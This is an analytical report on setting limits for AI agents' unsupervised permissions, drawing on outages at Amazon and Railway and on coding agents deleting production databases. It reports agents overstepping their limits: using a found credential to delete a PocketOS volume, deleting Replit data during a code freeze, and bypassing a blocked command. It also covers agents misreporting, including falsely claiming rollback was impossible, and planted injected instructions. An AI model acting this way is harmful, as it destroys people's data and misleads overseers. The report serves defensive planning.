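Tolerable downtime limits the length of each outage, but not the total across outages. An agent that took Cost Explorer down for 13 hours every fortnight would satisfy condition (1) each time, yet customers would be without the service for about two weeks a year. The formula for breaches per year would count none of these outages, because none would exceed the limit. An organisation needs a second limit, on total downtime over a month or a year, and should suspend the agent's permission when total downtime reaches it.

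The misconfigured role is a more serious problem for the rule, because Amazon was mistaken about what the engineer's role allowed and therefore about what the agent could reach. A planner working from the intended permissions might never have checked Cost Explorer's production environment. Amazon has not said what else the role covered. If it also covered a system with a small margin, the rule would have required approval, and Amazon was lucky that the agent deleted something the company could do without for half a day.

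After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon says it took these steps because it learns from every incident, not because this one had a large effect on customers. Peer review of access is a sensible response to a mistake about how much access to grant. A colleague who checks which permissions an engineer needs could catch an overly broad role once, before an agent inherits it. Approving the agent's changes one by one would leave the role as broad as before.

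### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon stood to lose much more from outages in its online shop. Four high-severity incidents hit the retail website in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff in an email that availability "has not been good recently" (Fortune, 2026).

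Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of the incidents, and NDTV repeated them:

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Shoppers unable to use checkout, see prices or open their accounts |
| Reported loss | 120,000 orders, with 1.6 million errors | 6.3 million orders |
| Cause given in the documents | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q | A production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process |

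The second outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern Time. Reports to Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m., according to Insurance Journal (2026). The reports came from only a small fraction of the people affected, so they show the outage's timing better than its size. Amazon at the time blamed a software code deployment.

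If the order figure is right, Amazon lost an average of about a million orders an hour, or 17,500 a minute. At that rate, it lost as many orders every seven minutes as it did in the whole 2 March incident. The actual rate would have varied as the site recovered, and the lasting loss was presumably smaller because some shoppers placed their orders later.

Few retailers would tolerate such losses for the six hours that recovery took, so the rule would have required a person to approve the change. Amazon apparently had an approval process, but someone deployed the change without using it. An organisation that relies on approval therefore needs deployment software that rejects unapproved changes, because someone in a hurry can ignore a written policy.

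Amazon issued a correction after the Financial Times linked the outages to AI. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI and says its systems allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have". The correction doesn't date the incident, but the description fits the one on 2 March, which the internal documents attributed partly to Q.

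On this account, the AI tool only gave advice, and an engineer made the change. ExxonMobil divides the work the same way with its oil-well agent. The Amazon engineer trusted the advice, so having a person involved didn't prevent the error. A person is a useful check on an agent only when they have another way to find out whether it is right, such as looking at the live settings of the system they are about to change.

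The wiki page was available throughout the incident, and the harm came from what was written on it. The wiki would also have looked harmless in a business impact analysis, because staff could probably manage without an internal reference page for days and could restore an earlier version if someone damaged it. A planner would therefore give it a long tolerable downtime and let an agent edit it freely. To set suitable recovery limits, the planner would need to account for every system that engineers change based on the wiki, which is much harder than listing the software that connects to it.

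Amazon's account may understate AI's role. Treadwell's document for a meeting on the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, according to a CNBC report cited by Roytburg. Amazon's correction covers one week of incidents, while the deleted phrase described a longer period, so both could be true. Amazon has not published a list of the earlier incidents and their causes.

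### The 90-day reset

Treadwell then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that Amazon classes as Tier 1. In internal documents that NDTV quotes, he said the measures were temporary and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business.

Engineers needed two people to review their work before changing one of these systems. They also had to record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* also lists audits by executives. For the longer term, Treadwell promised "deterministic" safeguards, which apply fixed rules, and "agentic" ones, which use AI.

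The reset applied to a system whether a person or an AI tool had written the change. Some news reports described a narrower measure, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, also describes additional senior reviews for such changes. An Amazon spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that these engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* in the trade publication Canadian Occupational Safety. The denial is consistent with the reset, under which two people would review any change to a Tier-1 system, AI-assisted or not.

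Basing review on the system makes sense for the same reason as the permission rule. A broken checkout page affects customers equally whether an agent, an engineer or an engineer following an agent's advice caused the failure. This approach also avoids arguments about how much AI help makes a change "AI-assisted", which would be hard to settle at a company where most engineers use such tools.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two people work. In the earlier online shop example, each review costs $5 and one in 1,000 changes contains a harmful error. If two reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. The second reviewer therefore adds 25 percentage points for $5, which is worthwhile if the average harmful error costs more than $20,000. If each catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers, the second adds about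 12 points and the threshold rises to about $43,000.

The average loss from a harmful error in Amazon's retail systems could easily exceed either figure. Even if each lost order cost the company only $1, the outage of 5 March would have cost $6.3 million. If one in 100 harmful errors caused such an outage, the average loss would be at least $63,000. But two reviewers who check a change against the same outdated wiki are not independent, so the second may catch nothing the first missed.

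More review also does little to shorten an outage once a bad change gets through. Amazon didn't explain in its statements why a faulty deployment disrupted the site for about six hours. If staff were slow to find the cause, better monitoring would help, but if they found it right away and couldn't reverse the change, Amazon would need a faster way to restore the previous version. The documentation requirement might help with both, since a record of recent changes gives staff a place to start.

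### How Amazon chose the 335 systems

According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, the reset covered services that directly affect customers, had suffered several incidents affecting orders since the previous year, and belonged to organisations run by vice presidents. These criteria do not include measured recovery time. Amazon may consider recovery objectives when it assigns a system to Tier 1, but it has not published its definition of Tier 1.

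Effect on customers is a reasonable substitute for a short tolerable downtime. At 17,500 orders a minute, even a five-minute fault at checkout would lose Amazon 87,500 orders. Amazon might therefore find the fictional shop's five-minute recovery too slow, and a rule based on margin would then also require approval.

The criteria are less suitable for the rest of the list. The 335 systems probably vary widely in how quickly staff can restore them, yet a change to any of them required two reviewers. Amazon could have used measured recovery times to relax the reset for some systems and tighten it for others.

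Unlike the rule's two conditions, a history of incidents helps to estimate how often errors happen. But requiring several past incidents excludes any system that has never failed, even if nobody knows how to restore it, and any system that has failed only once, however badly.

Direct effect on customers is also too narrow a criterion. A service that shoppers never see may supply data to many that they do see, and a powerful tool can do damage even if it isn't on the list. AWS made a similar argument in comments to NIST on how to define critical software. It said an advertisement-blocking browser extension could do serious damage to a critical back-end system if a user with high privileges ran it, while a network monitoring tool with read-only access and no outbound internet connection might not be critical. By that reasoning, a list of systems to protect should be based on the permissions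 of the people and agents who can change them. Amazon's published criteria would not have covered either the wiki or the overly broad role behind the Cost Explorer outage.

### After the 90 days

The reset would have ended in early June 2026. As of early December, neither Amazon nor the press appears to have published any results, so it is unknown whether outages became less frequent, how much the extra review slowed engineers down, or whether Amazon kept any of the measures.

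Even a published fall in incidents would be hard to interpret. Amazon chose systems that had recently failed several times, and some of those failures were bad luck, so the same systems would probably have failed less often in the next three months anyway. Severe incidents are also rare enough for chance to matter. Suppose the 335 systems average six independent severe incidents every 90 days. If the reset had no effect, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer, which would look like a drop of at least half.

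Amazon's engineering leaders acknowledge a similar difficulty in judging AI tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains a memo that tells the company's software engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible. The memo recommends measuring long-term outcomes but warns that these can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. It calls simpler measures, such as the number of code changes and reviews, deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters. By that standard, a record that two people reviewed every change would not show that the reset had worked.

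Amazon could learn more by comparing incidents over the same period in the 335 systems and in any similar Tier-1 systems it left out. It would need to count incidents per change, since a drop might only mean that engineers had postponed their work. Recording how long staff took to notice and reverse each fault would also give Amazon the measured recovery times that its criteria lacked.

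## Three databases deleted by coding agents

Amazon misjudged what one engineer's role could access, but the mistake did it little harm. Three much smaller organisations had more to lose when AI coding agents deleted their production databases between July 2025 and April 2026. All three appear to have recovered their data, but each had reason to think for a while that it was permanently lost.

### The deletion at PocketOS

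PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. In April 2026, PocketOS was using the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

The company's founder describes what happened next in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent found that a credential didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send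 a single command, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds with no confirmation step. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to be lost too. The newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

Sources give different dates for the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April. The correct date is therefore Friday 24 April, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives.

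On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket.

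Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the agent's command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that they survived too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

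Some records of the incident predate the recovery or leave it out. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. When Crane wrote his post, he had waited 30 hours for an answer, but PocketOS was already running again on old data. It recovered the rest of its data about two days after the deletion.

### The agent's reach and its task

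The agent could reach PocketOS's production database as well as its staging environment. A planner who applied the permission rule to staging would have checked the wrong system and probably let the agent work unsupervised, because PocketOS could do without a test system for days and losing test data would hardly matter.

Both conditions have to hold for everything the agent can reach, and the production database failed both. PocketOS noticed the deletion within ten minutes but needed about two days to recover all the data, so condition (1) fails for any tolerable downtime shorter than that. PocketOS hasn't published its tolerable downtime, but its customers needed their reservations the next morning. Condition (2) fails more clearly, because the newest backup the company knew it could restore was three months old.

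The limit that applies to an agent is therefore the strictest one among the systems it can access. If its credentials cover nine systems that can be down for a week and one that can be down for an hour, the organisation has to be able to reverse the agent's mistakes within an hour, even if none of the agent's tasks involves the one-hour system.

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) distinguish an agent's mandate (what people have authorised it to accomplish) from its effective authority (what it can cause with its tools and credentials). They describe three developers on one team who had turned off approvals for their coding agents because the requests slowed them down. The developers' computers also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables, which turned out to be temporary tables the developers had meant to discard.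 The controls did not distinguish temporary tables from critical ones, so the team avoided harm only because its tasks happened to involve temporary ones. This is one anonymised case, so it does not show how common such arrangements are. Salomon and colleagues recommend treating the gap between mandate and effective authority as a vulnerability that stays open until somebody narrows the agent's access, adds a missing control or formally accepts the risk.

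Written instructions didn't limit what PocketOS's agent could do. Its rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and when Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later explanation of its own action may not describe the real cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) concludes that the damage an agent can do depends on its capabilities, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of them.

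Crane says he didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. An organisation therefore has to check what a token permits rather than rely on what it was created for. The check has to cover every credential the agent could find, such as those in old configuration files on a developer's laptop.

It is uncertain how often agents use credentials that nobody gave them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents restricted database accounts and planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. They mostly did so after the database refused a command, much as the PocketOS agent looked for a token when its own credentials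 didn't work. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their data, and the models they tested were small enough to run on local hardware, whereas PocketOS was using a far more capable one.

### Whether the data could come back

Before the deletion, the available evidence suggested that it would be irreversible. A version of Railway's documentation from February 2026 warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked on Railway's forum whether any copy remained (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the command caused "an immediate, permanent deletion". Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it through its dashboard. The reply didn't mention disaster backups, and it isn't public whether Railway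 had one for that customer.

A careful planner at PocketOS would therefore have recorded that there was no recent clean copy, and the rule would have required approval. Railway did have a copy, but requiring approval would still have been right because PocketOS didn't know how old the copy was or how long restoring it would take, and Railway hadn't promised to provide it.

After the recovery, some customers made the opposite mistake and expected Railway to be able to restore their data. In early May, one of them deleted the contents of a production database with a command run inside it, then asked Railway to check its disaster backups (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A forum reply said that Railway had safeguards for the loss of a volume, as at PocketOS, but that this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid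 command. The person who replied isn't marked as an employee, so the reply may not reflect Railway's official position. Customers in this position had nothing to restore unless they had made their own backups. This customer had saved a copy of the database's files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log.

So the same database can have several recovery times, depending on how an agent damages it. The planner should use the longest one the agent could cause. If an agent can delete both a volume and the tables on it, being able to restore a deleted volume isn't enough.

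The recovery time should also include the wait for help. Railway restored the data in 30 minutes, but PocketOS waited about two days for the restore to begin. A drill that started with the right engineer and backup would have missed almost all the delay. An organisation that depends on its provider for a clean copy should find out what response time its support contract guarantees, including at weekends, and add that time to condition (1).

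### Replit and DataTalks.Club

PocketOS's data survived because the provider held a copy the agent couldn't delete. The same was true in two earlier cases, although people learned of the copies in different ways.

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs software for users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

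The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Documentation quoted by The Stack says a rollback includes database changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company's backups could restore a project in one click, according to NDTV.

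If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could have restored at once. A false report that nothing was wrong would have been worse, because it would have delayed the start of recovery. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials in which agents did damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports that agents did write, they missed or denied the change. An organisation should therefore base its time to notice on monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent, and ask a person or consult the provider's documentation about recovery.

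DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering. In March 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, an account of a deletion on 26 February. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform found no existing infrastructure and started to build a duplicate set.

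Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The file listed the whole production system. When the agent proposed a single command to delete everything Terraform managed, Grigorev thought this meant the duplicates and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the servers, network and database of the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the database's automatic snapshots.

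AWS, which hosted it, had kept a snapshot that didn't appear in Grigorev's account. He had to upgrade his support plan to get a fast response, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff answered in 40 minutes, but AWS took about 24 hours to restore the snapshot.

This deletion differs from the one at PocketOS because Grigorev approved it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for approving the command and doesn't blame the agent. Requiring approval alone would not have prevented this, since he approved the command without seeing which resources it would delete. He now has Terraform list the planned changes, reads the list and runs the commands himself.

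| | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | On a staging task, the agent used a token it had found to delete the production volume | An agent in development deleted production data during a code freeze | The agent ran a deletion command with a state file that listed the production system |
| Downtime | Running on old data by the next day; full data back in about 2 days | No published figure | About 24 hours |
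| Data lost | Three months' at first; apparently none after the recovery | None reported after the rollback | None reported, though the snapshot was 21 hours old |
| Who held the clean copy | Railway | Replit | AWS |
| First belief about recovery | Only a three-month-old backup remained | The agent said a rollback was impossible | Grigorev expected to use the nightly snapshot, then found it missing |

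The 21 hours run from the nightly snapshot, which AWS took at 2 a.m., to the deletion. Grigorev describes everything as restored but doesn't mention whether students had submitted work in that time. If they had, and AWS had no newer backup, that work would have been lost. The platform would have met condition (2) only with an RPO of more than 21 hours.

Other organisations have been less fortunate, so it isn't safe to rely on a provider having an undisclosed copy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit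 weeks before release*.

### Delayed deletion

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay before permanent deletion to volumes deleted through its API. A deleted volume becomes unavailable immediately, but the customer can restore it during those 48 hours (Railway's *Changelog #0288*).

Delayed deletion greatly reduces the time to restore in condition (1). PocketOS noticed the deletion within ten minutes and could have reversed it itself instead of waiting two days for its provider. Delayed deletion also helps with condition (2). The retained volume contains everything up to the moment of deletion, so the age of the clean copy is effectively zero, and a deleted database can't take in new entries that a restore would discard.

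The delay adds a deadline:

time to notice + time to request the undo ≤ 48 hours

Staff would notice the loss of a busy database long before that, but they might not notice the loss of an archive. If an agent deleted an archive at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, Railway would already have removed the data. An automatic email about each deletion would help if someone read it over the weekend.

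Some experimental evidence supports keeping a copy whenever something is deleted. Kaya and colleagues tested nine database systems with their default settings and found that Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, permanently lost no protected records in 432 trials. MySQL and SQLite each had permanent losses in 15% of trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have helped rebuild the data. They also ran the Cassandra recovery seconds after each mistake, so the result doesn't show what would happen if staff noticed days later.

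Delayed deletion doesn't cover every way of destroying data. A customer who had replaced a volume in May learned on Railway's forum that the grace period applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping one (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). Delayed deletion also can't reverse a command that deletes or overwrites records inside a database. It protects an organisation only if the agent can't bypass it. Railway's dashboard already had the delay in April, but the agent bypassed it by using the API.

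### Narrow tokens

With a narrow token, fewer systems have to meet the two conditions, but errors still take as long to notice and systems still take as long to restore. If PocketOS's agent had been able to reach only staging, the planner could have ignored the production database's limits on downtime and data loss.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit one to a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token. These limits restrict where a token works but apparently not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway also offers connections for AI tools that use short-lived tokens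 and leave none on the user's disk. If PocketOS had used one, the agent would have found no token there.

Restricting particular actions also has limits. Kaya and colleagues tested the restricted accounts that database makers recommend, most of which can't delete whole tables but can delete the rows in them. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, using these accounts barely changed the loss of original records. Much of that loss came from trials in which the data the agent was reading contained a hidden instruction, planted by the researchers, to delete records. An agent that has to edit records needs permission to change them, and a faulty edit can do as much harm as a deletion. The organisation still needs a clean copy of the systems an agent is supposed to work on.

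Some organisations block dangerous commands instead. Grigorev considers this weaker than cutting off access, and recounts a story he read online about an agent that couldn't run a deletion command and wrote a program to do the same thing. In scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, a list of blocked commands did as well as the restricted accounts for five of nine kinds of mistake, better for three and worse for one. However, they had written the list alongside the mistakes, which favoured the list. The scripts also didn't look for another way to do what was blocked, as an agent might.

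### Backups that no agent credential can delete

A backup outside the agent's reach supplies the clean copy that condition (2) requires. Whether the condition is met then depends on how often the organisation makes a backup. PocketOS would probably have needed backups more often than nightly, because a rental firm can't easily manage without the previous day's bookings.

The backup also has to be stored where an agent won't mistake it for clutter. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents caused permanent losses in 392 trials. In 215 of those, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored beside the original. One task asked the agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In another, they deleted the backup to free up disk space. In the same researchers' scripted tests on four database systems, the minimum backups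 recommended by database makers reversed every loss of protected records.

Railway now explains in its documentation that its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but disappear if someone wipes the volume. To protect against a wipe, it recommends logical dumps, which are files containing the database's contents that a customer can store elsewhere. A dump protects against an agent only if the agent can't find a credential for the place where it is stored. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while relying on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. The process that makes the backups should therefore have its own credentials, kept off any machine where the agent runs. Software that undoes an agent's actions, which a later section covers, needs the same protection for whatever it restores from.

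Grigorev now exports his database every night to files that Terraform doesn't manage, and he has turned on protection against deletion of the database. The files and the database are in the same AWS account as before, and he acknowledges that someone could remove the protection with a command. An agent with broad credentials for the account could also remove it. This matters less for Grigorev, who no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, but an organisation that wanted its agent to work unsupervised would need to keep the copies in a separate account.

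Grigorev's most useful change for condition (1) is a daily restore test. Each night, an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that it can read from it. It then stops the database but keeps it until the next one is ready, so a recent copy is always available to start and Grigorev pays only for its storage. He had never tested a full restore before February and ended up waiting a day for one. He now has his recovery time measured every night.

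## Railway, May 2026: how a hidden dependency spread an outage

Less than four weeks after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway, which hosted the database, had a much larger outage. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. Google restored access within minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours and spread to servers outside Google Cloud because they had a dependency inside it.

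Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as automated but doesn't attribute it to an AI agent. An agent with permission to change an organisation's cloud settings could still cause a similar outage, and a planner who checked only the system the agent was changing would not foresee it.

### Eight hours from a short suspension

Railway runs its customers' programs, or workloads, on Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, which it calls Railway Metal. Visitors' requests first reach Railway's edge proxies, servers that pass each request to the right workload. The proxies get their routes from the network control plane, which tracks where every workload runs. In May, the control plane's API ran on Google Cloud, along with Railway's dashboard and databases.

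| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Monitoring detects that Railway's API is failing and alerts engineers |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google Cloud has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the servers are still stopped and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | The proxies' saved routes begin to expire, and workloads on AWS and Metal become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
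| 01:38 | The network works again and visitors' requests get through |
| 02:47 | GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests, which blocks some logins and new builds |
| 04:00 | The API, dashboard and login system work |
| 06:14 | Railway ends the repair and starts monitoring |

Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, but the first alert came ten minutes earlier, so the suspension had probably begun by 22:10 and lasted about 20 minutes. Most of the outage came afterwards, because Railway and Google had to restore the disks, servers and network separately. The workloads on AWS and Metal kept running, but nobody could reach them for about three hours.

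Railway and Google appear to disagree about whether Google warned customers. Khanduri and De Arkland say the suspension was incorrect and affected many accounts, and that individual customers got no advance notice. According to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users. Google had not published an explanation when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* appeared.

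### Why Railway's tests missed the dependency

Railway had built the control plane to survive the loss of several machines or an availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a provider's region). It had tested this in staging and with live traffic before introducing the system a few months earlier. But all the zones belonged to the same Google account, so the suspension stopped them together. Railway's founder wrote in a post reproduced by Backlist that losing every zone in one cloud "was not in our threat model".

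Railway knew that it relied on Google. In an FAQ quoted by The Stack, it says it left its API and database on Google Cloud when it moved fully onto its own hardware in March 2025 because it considered the risk acceptable. That decision would have been reasonable if losing them only stopped customers from using the dashboard and deploying new versions, but it was a poor one once every workload needed Google Cloud for its routes.

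Earlier outages could have made the risk look smaller than it was. *Incident Report* (Over, 2025) describes an 86-minute outage in October 2025 that took down most of Railway's user-facing controls but left running services and networking working. Railway's *Network control plane outage*, an undated status notice, also lists running services as unaffected. The October outage lasted longer than the saved routes did in May, so whatever supplied the routes had probably kept working. If so, the October outage could not have shown Railway what would happen when that supply failed.

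### How a cache hides a dependency

The proxies kept their routes in a cache, a local copy of information they would otherwise have to fetch. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* distinguishes hard dependencies, which a system can't function without, from soft ones, whose loss can go unnoticed or be tolerable for a while. A hard dependency looks soft when its information is cached, because the system can keep working without it until the copy expires.

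TechRadar reports that existing workloads kept working for about 15 minutes. Khanduri and De Arkland's timeline fits this if the suspension began at 22:20, but they also write that the network continued for an hour. Some routes may have lasted longer than others. Disconnecting the control plane for ten minutes as a test would probably have revealed no problem. The test would have to last longer than every cache, or the testers would have to clear the caches first.

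They should also restart some of the systems while the dependency is missing. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), an article by Google engineers, advises asking what a service does without a dependency both at startup and during normal operation. A proxy might work for an hour on saved routes but have none after a restart.

Keeping the routes longer would have helped Railway, because the workloads on Metal hadn't moved and most of the old routes would presumably still have worked. But old routes become less accurate as workloads move, and could eventually send visitors to the wrong server. Treynor and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which a system relies on cached data for a while but stops when the data is too old to be useful.

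A cache also makes an agent's mistake harder to notice. Suppose an agent shuts down a routing service at noon, checks at 12:05 that every website still works, and moves on to another task. The websites fail at 12:15, when the cached routes expire, and engineers may first suspect whatever changed most recently. Monitoring the routing service itself would avoid most of this delay. Railway's first alert came from failing API checks, 25 minutes before its cached routes began to expire.

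### How limits pass through dependencies

If customers can't check out without logging in, a shop's limit for its login service has to take checkout into account. Login must return early enough for checkout to restart before checkout's own limit. More generally:

limit for a dependency = the smallest of its own tolerable downtime and, for each system that needs it, (that system's limit + time it can run without the dependency − time it takes to restart)

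The fictional online shop rated its login service separately, with a tolerable downtime of 24 hours. Suppose checkout can be down for 4 hours, longer than in the earlier example, and takes 1 hour to restart after login returns. Checkout has no cache that would let it run without login, so login can be down for at most 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 hours.

The shop needs 8 hours to recover from an error in the login service. Once the shop counts a system that the owner had left out, the service's margin falls from 16 hours to −5. The agent may therefore no longer change the service unsupervised, even though the service and the agent are the same as before.

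The shop could regain the margin by restoring login faster. If restoring took 1 hour instead of 6, and noticing and redoing work still took 1 hour each, the total would be exactly 3 hours. The shop could also let customers buy without an account, which would make login a soft dependency of checkout. That would be the only solution if checkout had the 30-minute limit used earlier, because checkout would take an hour to restart however quickly login recovered.

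A system's limit also constrains the systems it depends on. If the login service takes 30 minutes to start after the office network returns, the network has to be back within 2.5 hours. Planners should start with the systems customers use and work down to their dependencies, which will often need stricter limits than their owners would have chosen.

A service's limit on data loss also applies to its dependencies. An error in the login service could erase 2 hours of new accounts, which is within that service's recovery point objective (RPO) of 4 hours. But the order database would still contain orders from customers whose accounts were lost. Unless the shop could rebuild those accounts from the orders, new accounts would need the order database's RPO of 15 minutes.

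The restart time can matter more than the original failure. Railway took 7 hours and 45 minutes to finish its repair after Google restored access. A customer with a 4-hour limit on downtime, whose workload was among the last to return, would have exceeded that limit even if Google had lifted the suspension immediately. To use the formula, Railway's planners would have needed to know how long a restart took with every Google server stopped, which is much harder to measure than how long it takes to restart one server.

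### Where the calculation breaks

The formula works only if the organisation has recorded the links between its systems. *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) describes how Google found in early 2022 that Google Pay's page of past purchases was fetching merchants' details from the Canonical Store, an internal database behind Google Maps. Engineers had not designed the store to serve the public, and its owners didn't know that Google Pay's users relied on it. If an analyst had asked the owners how long the store could be down, they could honestly have given a limit that was far too long.

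About 30 services in Google's search, advertising and commerce businesses relied on internal Maps systems in this way. Service owners usually know their immediate users and suppliers but not the rest of the chain, which can be ten or more services long. An analyst therefore has to ask the system owners on both sides of each link, and may still miss some links.

Systems can fail together even when they were deliberately separated. Google used a queue to keep faults in the system that moderated changes to business listings from reaching users, but the queue relied on that system's database. When the database had trouble, 12% of merchants couldn't create a listing and 1% couldn't edit one. The two sides would have looked independent on a diagram that showed only the queue.

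Other dependencies cause problems only during recovery. Railway relies on GitHub, the code-hosting service, to log users in and start builds. Railway's caches normally kept down the number of requests it sent to GitHub. The outage cleared those caches, and the resulting burst of requests made GitHub limit Railway's access. Railway had avoided such a limit when recovering from an earlier incident. GitHub was working throughout, so planning only for a GitHub failure would not have revealed this problem.

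InfoQ reports that customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because the dashboard and API were both down. A backup that is safe from an agent may still be useless during an outage if it can only be retrieved through the system that has failed.

Circular dependencies make the formula impossible to satisfy. Suppose the shop's login service needs the network in order to start, and engineers need the login service to get into the tools that restart the network. If login takes 30 minutes to restart and the network takes 1 hour, then:

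- limit for login ≤ limit for network − 1 hour
- limit for network ≤ limit for login − 30 minutes

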